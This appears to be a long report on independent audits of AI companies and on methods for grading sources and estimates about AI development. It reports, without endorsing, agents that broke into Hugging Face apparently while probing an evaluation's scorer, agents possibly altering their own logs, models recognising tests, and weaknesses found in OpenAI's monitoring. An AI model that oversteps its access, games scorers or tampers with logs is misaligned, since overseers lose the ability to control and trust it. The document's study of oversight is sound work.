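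An assessor with API access can find out what a model does in a test, but needs more access to find out why. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when a behaviour first appeared. Training data and reward records show whether the developer accidentally encouraged it. Logs of internal use show whether the model behaves the same way during real work, and staff can say whether the company follows its written procedures.

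Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's weights and internal activity (white-box access). Without it, they may not notice that a model has recognised a test, because the reasoning text doesn't always show this. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's predecessor had already said after its early work on GPT-4 that it would need to test the final version, and train the model further itself, before it could judge the risks reliably.

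Even an accurate audit can mislead if people apply its findings too widely. A company might give assessors its public chatbot, with every safeguard in place, while its engineers use a version that can edit the company's code. Or it might connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as if it represented the whole company. They want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

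At level 3, auditors would also check the company's records of how it used its chips. They could compare these records with outside estimates of its data centres' capacity. If the records accounted for only half of the computing work the sites could do, the auditors would have a reason to ask about the rest, although the chips might have been idle.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that deep access is of limited use without enough time. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, initially had two days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR published the results on 26 August 2026 and called the investigation "brief" in the title of its report.

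According to that report, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading eight hours a day for all six days, the three investigators would have had about seven seconds for each item, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which, the report acknowledged, have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details.

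Some of an AI reader's findings are easier to check than others. If it flags a message in which one agent sent another a stolen password, an investigator can open the message and check. If it finds that no agent objected to the attack, the investigator would have to search everything again to confirm that. Reading a random sample of the messages the AI set aside partly solves this problem. If a person read 300 of them and found nothing important, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the messages set aside were important, but that could still mean several hundred out of 70,000.

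Findings about motive are also harder to check than findings about actions. METR wrote that the attack seemed to come mainly from an effort to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. It was right to hedge, because that conclusion depends on interpreting the reasoning of many agents.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the records. An agent might have altered its own logs before anyone copied them, a danger METR raised in October when it argued that companies should protect their logging tools as critical security equipment. The team studied only one incident, but California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that it was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may produce documents that no assessor has seen, because a court can order a company to hand them over.

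The investigators had some of the access of a level 2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but less time than a typical level 1 audit takes. Their report is good evidence that particular events happened, but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI's agents behave in general.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". Companies and assessors then had to agree on what this meant. Reuters reported that both companies, worried about leaks of trade secrets, wanted significant control over what assessors could publish. That was before its 15 October report, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

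METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three subjects to investigate: a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may hide signs of worse behaviour; whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without getting caught; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have.

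Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what it had to remove.

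Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

The non-profit SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can refuse to let SecureBio publish the review, so publication wouldn't show that Anthropic would have allowed a less favorable one.

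Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the arrangement is meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, but six people may not be enough to do that. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who can draw on decades of established practice. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, although six people with no fixed end date can do far more than three people with six days.

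### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms, which differ for each assessor:

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
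| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and approved staff | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

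METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. The two have also agreed in principle to a second, wider study of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

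Apollo's redaction terms are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may also withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

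OpenAI keeps more control over what its staff say. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in June. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's claim. The rule prevents assessors from publishing gossip as fact. It also gives the company a say over whether they can publish information missing from the documents, which is the evidence they most need from staff.

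The assessors also cannot freely choose whom to talk to. OpenAI approves the employees who work with Apollo. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with something awkward to report may well keep quiet, particularly after the October dismissals. METR's proposal for private interviews would have avoided this problem.

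Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, says Altman made an overpromise "that the company wants to quietly walk back."

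Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to particular safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also describes its agreements with them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September.

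The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who may speak only to approved colleagues, has no access to Slack and sees one project for six weeks does not have ordinary employee access. Ahmad's answer reasonably defends a different, more modest programme that tests specific claims.

Some of those claims will be much easier to support than others. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, which it can do from the reward records and checkpoints of a particular run. It will also examine whether models have ever tried to undermine their developers during internal use. It would need complete logs from every model and team to establish that, but its access covers only agreed models and periods. If Apollo finds no attempts, that finding will apply only to those models and periods.

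The new studies will at least have more time than the August investigation. Six people working for four months can do about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days on site. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix any problems before assessors publish them, so the public may have to wait for the findings. A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

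### Who pays the assessors

A company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its assessor has some influence over the result even if it never asks for changes. METR states that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks from frontier AI systems, and the August investigation fits that description. Donors fund it instead, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give METR access and free model use, which each company could withdraw, so refusing payment doesn't make it fully independent.

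Other assessors may accept money. According to the marketing site Stan Ventures, OpenAI offers outside testers funding or subsidised computing and says that neither depends on the results. That rules out the most direct pressure, but a tester that needs another contract still has a reason to please the developer.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocol covers disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods, which delay moves between an assessor and the company. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but he thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It is reasonable to treat Goodfire's project as help with safety research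 and to look to the other three for outside scrutiny.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at level 3 and above. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and companies in either direction, and rules that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. At present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and both chose METR. METR can therefore compare the two companies from the inside, which few outsiders can do. But if it tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it will probably do so at both companies.

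METR's access also makes it an attractive target for spies and hackers. On 31 August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers who limit what assessors may see can point to incidents like these. Brundage and colleagues suggest having assessors work on the company's premises or on monitored company computers, as METR's staff at Anthropic now do.

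## Grading sources and combining evidence

A monitor studying one AI company may have a satellite image of its data centre, a test score for its latest model, a figure from an investor memo and an engineer's account of an unannounced project. To reach a judgement, the monitor grades each item, traces it to its origin, compares possible explanations, combines the numbers and states the result with its uncertainty. Most of the formal rules for doing this come from intelligence agencies. Researchers have tested only some of these rules, and some of those tested performed badly.

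### A letter and a number

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. An analyst gives the source a letter and the information a number:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
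| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

In the US Army's version, which Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, an A source has a history of complete reliability and an E source has a history of invalid information. An F source is one the analyst knows too little about to judge, so it may turn out to be highly reliable.

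The code grades the source and the information separately because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. A rumour might get B4 if it comes from an engineer whose earlier tips were nearly all correct but conflicts with the company's building permits. An anonymous post about a chip order would get F1 if the supplier's and the shipper's records both confirmed it. The source's letter grade also depends on the subject, since the same engineer could be a B on the model she trains and an F on the company's finances.

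People find the two grades hard to separate and mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. They also interpret the codes inconsistently. US Army captains once used the grades of reports about two camps to judge which camp was more likely to be attacked. They also gave a probability for each grade separately. In a third of cases, their two answers conflicted or were ambiguous. More recently, 74 Canadian and British analysts thought that confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than improbable information from a reliable one (A5), but they called the A5 information more trustworthy. A monitor should therefore explain each grade in a sentence beside it.

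### Where the 50,000 chips came from

Grading doesn't work if the analyst grades the wrong source. Several reports may look independent but go back to one person, which analysts call circular reporting. To detect it, an analyst traces each report's attributions back to whoever saw, measured or estimated the thing reported, then counts those origins instead of the publications. When a report gives no attribution, round numbers and unusual phrases that also appear in other reports are clues to a shared origin.

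In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). American rules barred the export of these Nvidia chips to China. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on social media, according to Sherwood News, which described most of the suspicion about DeepSeek's chips as speculation. Musk's reply added no evidence. Within days, The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek AI 'using banned Nvidia H100' chips despite ban* (2025) called Wang's claim a "revelation", though he had presented it as his understanding.

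SemiAnalysis soon published its own estimate of around 50,000 "Hopper" chips. It pointed out that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s, because Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that also includes the H800 and the much slower H20. TechSpot reported the estimate as roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and orders for H20s, all shared with High-Flyer, the investment firm that created DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* called the estimate a "finding", although SemiAnalysis had presented it as a belief.

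The type of chip matters because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the whole stock would equal about 24,500 H100s, about half of what Wang claimed.

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, which is consistent with both estimates because a company can own many more chips than it uses in one training run. TechSpot gave that number for R1, a later model built on V3.

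These are reasonable grades for the three claims:

| Claim | Origin | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s | Wang | F4 | He has no known record of counting chips and gave no source, and SemiAnalysis disputes the type |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips | SemiAnalysis | B3 | It does detailed work on chip supply, but nobody has confirmed this number independently |
| 2,048 H800s for one training run | DeepSeek | C2 | DeepSeek has an interest in looking efficient, but the number fits the model's published size and training data |

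All the reports of a 50,000-chip stock therefore come from at most two sources, Wang and SemiAnalysis, and only Wang claimed that the chips were H100s. Even these two may not be independent, since they gave the same round number within days of each other and could have heard it from the same people in the industry.

Counting copied reports as independent can make a monitor far too confident. Suppose a monitor initially sees a 20% chance that a claim is true, or odds of 1 to 4, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Five independent reports would raise them to 243 to 4, or 98%. If four of the five merely copied the other, the probability should still be 43%.

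Copying also tends to remove the original doubts. Dhami (2018) warns that when analysts build on earlier intelligence reports, misunderstandings about uncertainty can accumulate. A monitor should check Wang's own words before deciding how sure he was.

### Comparing explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses is the best-known structured technique for weighing evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the agency published in 1999. The analyst lists all plausible explanations, then checks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them is useless for choosing between them. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, then checks whether that choice depends on one or two doubtful items.

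Applied to DeepSeek, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 mixed Hopper chips | Only a few thousand chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| SemiAnalysis is confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent over $500 million on chips | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Nvidia says DeepSeek's work complied with export rules | Against | Partly against | Fits |

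DeepSeek's training run received a lot of attention but doesn't help to choose between the explanations. Nvidia's statement, which Saleem reports in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*, is evidence against DeepSeek having a large stock of H100s. However, Nvidia would be embarrassed if its chips had reached China illegally. A mixed stock is the best explanation, but SemiAnalysis is the only source of evidence against a small stock.

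The technique makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but it is doubtful that it makes judgements more accurate. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues reported a test comparing intelligence analysts who had just learned the technique and used it with analysts from the same intake who had no such training and worked as they liked. The trained analysts were better at assessing which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

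The test suggests that a monitor with extra time should ask two more colleagues for independent estimates before drawing a larger table, though one test on an artificial problem can't show that the technique never helps. Using more people also helps with quality control. When trained raters marked intelligence reports against official American standards, individual raters agreed poorly, and only groups of at least three produced dependable marks.

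A former official warns in The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* that formal methods can become a performance analysts put on for their managers. A monitor who fills in the table after reaching a conclusion is doing the same thing.

### Averaging estimates

Analysts can average numerical estimates of the same quantity. Errors in estimates of power or chip counts, for example, are usually proportional to the size of the quantity, so it makes sense to average them on a logarithmic scale. For two estimates, this means multiplying them and taking the square root. Estimates of 90 and 120 MW for a site average to about 104 MW.

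Suppose that each of *n* estimates is within a factor *k* of the truth 80% of the time, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Then the average is within this factor 80% of the time:

Combined factor = *k*^√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*)

Epoch AI's estimates of a new site's computer power have a factor of about 1.4. With that value, the formula gives:

| Number of estimates | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
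|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

For the 104 MW site, combining two independent estimates would give an 80% range of about 82 to 132 MW. If their errors were correlated, the range would widen to 76 to 143 MW. Ten strongly correlated estimates combined are less accurate than two independent ones. Errors correlate when analysts use the same cooling model, the same company statement or the same assumption about how much power a chip needs. An estimate based on cooling equipment and one based on the chip supplier's invoices would be much closer to independent.

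The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale and share no bias, and that all estimates are equally accurate and get equal weight. If the same wrong assumption makes every estimate 20% too high, their average will also be 20% too high.

Weighting estimates equally can also give a worse result than using the best one alone. For example, averaging an estimate with a factor *k* of 1.4 equally with an independent one whose factor is 2 gives a factor of about 1.47. The best weights are proportional to 1 ÷ (ln *k*)², or roughly 81% and 19% here, and they reduce the factor to 1.35.

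When two estimates differ widely, analysts should look for a mistake before averaging them. If the estimates are independent and each is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, they should differ by more than a factor of about 2.1 only one time in 20. Estimates can also match while measuring different things, as with the 50,000 H100s and the 50,000 Hopper chips, and averaging those would be meaningless.

### Probability and confidence

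A finished judgement needs both a probability and a statement of confidence. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for the country's analysts, distinguishes the two in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Probability is how likely a statement is to be true. Analytical confidence, which PHIA rates as high, moderate or low, is how sound and stable the basis for that probability is. Confidence depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

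Someone who has examined a coin closely can give a 50% probability of heads with high confidence. A monitor might also give a 50% probability that a company has started a training run, but based on one unnamed source. The next phone call could move that estimate to 10% or 90%.

Probability and confidence are partly connected. An analyst who judges a claim 99% likely leaves almost no room for new information to change that judgement, so it is hard to see how they could hold it with low confidence.

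American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive prohibits them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. Analysts also need to explain their confidence levels. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes gave confidence levels without explaining them.

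Each country also fixes what its probability words mean:

| United States | Range | United Kingdom | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
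| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

US intelligence analysts would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for a 50% chance.

Readers often interpret probability words differently from the official scales. In a survey of American analysts and policy officials, "highly likely" most often meant 90% to the analysts and 80% to the officials. Both groups most often took "unlikely" to mean 20%, which is below the British range for that word. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American terms on 924 people in 2019. When people saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%, while a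 separate table that readers could click on made little difference. Monitors should therefore print the range beside the word every time they use it.

Some practitioners think the scales are too fine-grained. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the official framework, and he proposes four ranges instead of seven. His evidence about how colleagues behave is useful, but his complaint that analysts have to work in steps of five percentage points is roughly true only at the extremes of the scale. "Unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 points.

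### Rewriting an official warning

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning to business leaders. The warning said that frontier AI models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence, and it put the timeline at months rather than years.

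"Anticipated" is not on either country's scale, and the agencies gave no confidence level or evidence. They also did not define what would happen within months. American officials and analysts have never agreed even on what "the next few years" means. In the survey, 19% thought it meant two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five.

Reports of the Five Eyes warning about AI cyber threats interpreted it differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took "months" to mean the time until powerful hacking models are publicly released. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its summary *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), told clients that advanced models were "likely" to increase cyber risk over the coming months, although the agencies had not used that word. NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* attributed the warning to the Five Eyes' oversight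 council instead of the agencies whose heads signed it, so anyone grading the source from that report would have graded the wrong organisation.

British analysts have a simple rule that would have prevented much of this. Under the standards that PHIA (2025) published, a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe, so that events could prove it wrong. An illustrative version of the warning, limited to what the public knew in June 2026, might read:

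> It is likely (55–75%) that by 22 June 2027 a government testing institute will report that an AI model, working alone, completed a simulated attack on an actively defended company network in at least half of its attempts. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Scores on hacking tests have risen quickly. In American government tests this spring, GPT-5.5 scored 71% on one set of challenges and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. But few public tests include active defenders, and we do not know how much they would slow a model down. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. We are more concerned now because models have improved at long tasks. We would lower our estimate if new models repeatedly failed once defenders responded.

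Anyone could check this version a year later, though the agencies may have secret evidence for a higher or lower probability and would need a separate judgement for their claim about defence.

The 2025 judgement in the example is real and shows that publishing in this form is possible. It comes from *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in which Britain's NCSC used the official probability scale throughout. The NCSC's head later signed the Five Eyes warning.

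In the agencies' defence, they were trying to get executives to act, and their advice to fix software quickly and limit access to important systems makes sense even if the probability is well below half. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* called the statement "light on details", but also reported that the American agency CISA, one of the signatories, had recently cut the deadline for fixing serious flaws in government networks to three days. Such a demanding deadline is better evidence of how seriously CISA took the threat than the word "anticipated".

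### How a monitor earns trust

Outsiders can judge a monitor by its record if its predictions have dates and clear outcomes. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but the prediction is still hard to score because someone would have to estimate how many attacks there would have been without AI.

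The NCSC's 2025 judgement on fully automated attacks is better, since it describes something that will either exist or not. But "to 2027" could mean up to the first or the last day of that year, and people may disagree about whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was "advanced". If such attacks arrive in time, that alone won't prove the NCSC wrong, because events that a good forecaster calls "unlikely" on the British scale should happen about three times in ten.

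Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a monitor should score below that.

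About 90% of a monitor's 90% intervals should contain the true value. If only 15 out of 20 do, the monitor is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated one would do that badly only about 4% of the time. Five intervals provide much less evidence, since even a well-calibrated monitor has a 41% chance of missing at least one. Monitors can also get a good hit rate by publishing uselessly wide intervals, so readers should check the width too.

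The main difficulty for AI monitors is learning the true values, since a company may never publish how many chips it had. Monitors should therefore predict some facts that will become public, such as a building's opening date or the capacity reported in a future filing, even if they care more about something else. For example, Epoch AI wrongly forecast that the Abilene data centre would pass 1 gigawatt in July 2026, and outsiders could discover the error.

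Published corrections are a good sign if they explain what was wrong and how much it mattered. Epoch AI, for example, identified the accounting error that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to its world total. The CIA's corrections are more troubling. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that in February 2026 the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products because they failed to meet standards of analysis and political independence. The president's advisory board had picked them out of hundreds, and the CIA released only three in full. The reports may have deserved it, but outsiders can't check the other 16 or see how the board chose. A monitor's corrections are suspect if they always move towards what its sponsor wants to hear.

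Access to data lets other people look for mistakes the monitor missed. PHIA tells British analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, including contrary evidence, for audit. Non-profit monitors can go further and publish their spreadsheets, with names removed where a source needs protection. Another analyst should first be able to reproduce the answer from the same data, which would catch arithmetic errors. Testing whether the answer is right requires a new estimate from different data, such as comparing an estimate based on an electricity bill with one based on a count of cooling units.

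### Deception and the wish to see a race

ODNI and PHIA both tell analysts to consider whether someone is hiding evidence or planting false evidence. It helps to consider how difficult the deception would be. A company that wants to look bigger can easily claim to have 100,000 chips, but installing extra cooling units costs money, and getting the utility, the chip supplier and the county to keep matching false records would be harder still. A company that wants to look smaller can truthfully describe one training run and not mention its other chips.

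The monitor then looks for traces that the suspected deceiver doesn't control. If the same company supplied the press release, the site tour and the "leaked" slide, their errors may be almost perfectly correlated. In that case, under the combining formula, averaging them would barely reduce the error.

Monitors can also be too suspicious. Wang said that DeepSeek couldn't talk about its H100s because they broke American export controls. Under that explanation, either silence or a denial from DeepSeek would support the claim. A monitor who suspects a hidden stock should say in advance what evidence would count against it, such as smuggling cases that add up to far fewer chips than claimed, or customs records that rule them out.

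Many people also want to find that a rival is racing ahead. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, until satellite photographs helped show that the Soviets had only a few intercontinental missiles. Wang has described AI as a war that the United States must win, according to Fortune, and his claim about DeepSeek suited that view. That is a reason to ask for his source, though he may still be right. Other people want to find that a rival is behind. A company selling shares may want its rivals to look weak, and a government may want to hear that its export controls are working.

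Analysts inside government may find it hard to resist such wishes. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that American intelligence staff are learning to stay silent because of a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances. If she is right, the judgements that agencies have stopped making deserve particular attention.

One safeguard is to imagine the same kind of evidence supporting the opposite conclusion. If a single executive had told CNBC, without giving a source, that DeepSeek had only 2,000 chips, few American newspapers would have called it a revelation. Another is to check the original wording. The Five Eyes agencies named no country in their June warning, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported it under the heading "Global AI wars" and cited unnamed officials who said fast progress in China and Japan was the reason for the urgency. The officials may have known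 the agencies' reasons or added their own.

In the same article, the security expert Alex Stamos says it is quite possible that China privately has very good models. He is right that it is possible, but there is little public evidence for it. A monitor should record this as a gap in the evidence and decide what observation would help fill it.

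## Agreeing on terms

Someone who asked in 2026 how far China's AI models were behind America's could find answers of eight months, four months, four to seven months and 2.7%. The first is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI published the second in May. The third comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, and the fourth from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. All four could be correct, because they measure different things:

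| Figure | Models compared | Tasks | Date | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro with publicly released American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | April 2026 | Time between the releases of equally able models |
| Epoch AI: 4 months | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones, from any country | Many benchmarks combined in one index | Average since January 2026 | The same |
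| UK AISI: 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best closed models | Hacking only | July 2026 | The same |
| Stanford: 2.7% | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whatever users of the Arena website asked | March 2026 | Difference in score as a share of the lower score |

### Differences of definition

Only CAISI and Stanford set out to compare countries, while Epoch AI and UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons differ because some American models are open-weight, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only through an API. The distinction hardly mattered in spring 2026, because leading Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. It would matter a great deal if Alibaba's closed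 models took the lead in China.

The period covered makes a larger difference. Using the same index, Epoch AI also compared China directly with the United States and found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The four-month average covers only the first five months of 2026.

Months and points can also give different impressions of the same gap. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, was the first American model to reach that level. The best American model was by then 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the lead to 7.8 points, but Kimi K2.6 was still five months behind. The lag in months is based on when an American model first reached Kimi K2.6's level, so the progress American models have made since then shows up only in the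 difference in points.

Stanford's 2.7% is the hardest figure to interpret. On Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score. But Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the predicted votes unchanged while shrinking the gap to 1.6%. Calculating the gap the same way from CAISI's scores would put GPT-5.5 58% ahead of V4 Pro. Stanford's report also gives two percentages for the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, 3.3% and 3.4%, probably because someone divided the same 49 points once by the higher score and once by the lower.

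Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is compatible with an eight-month lag on difficult tasks, because someone who asks for something simple, such as a recipe, may like both answers equally well. Stanford also cites research suggesting that a high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

Rankings are even less informative. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). It fell because other companies had released newer models, but its rank doesn't show whether it was a week or a year behind them.

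### Differences of fact

To find out what monitors really disagree about, it helps to hold the model constant. These are estimates for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026:

| Source | Tasks | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
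| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
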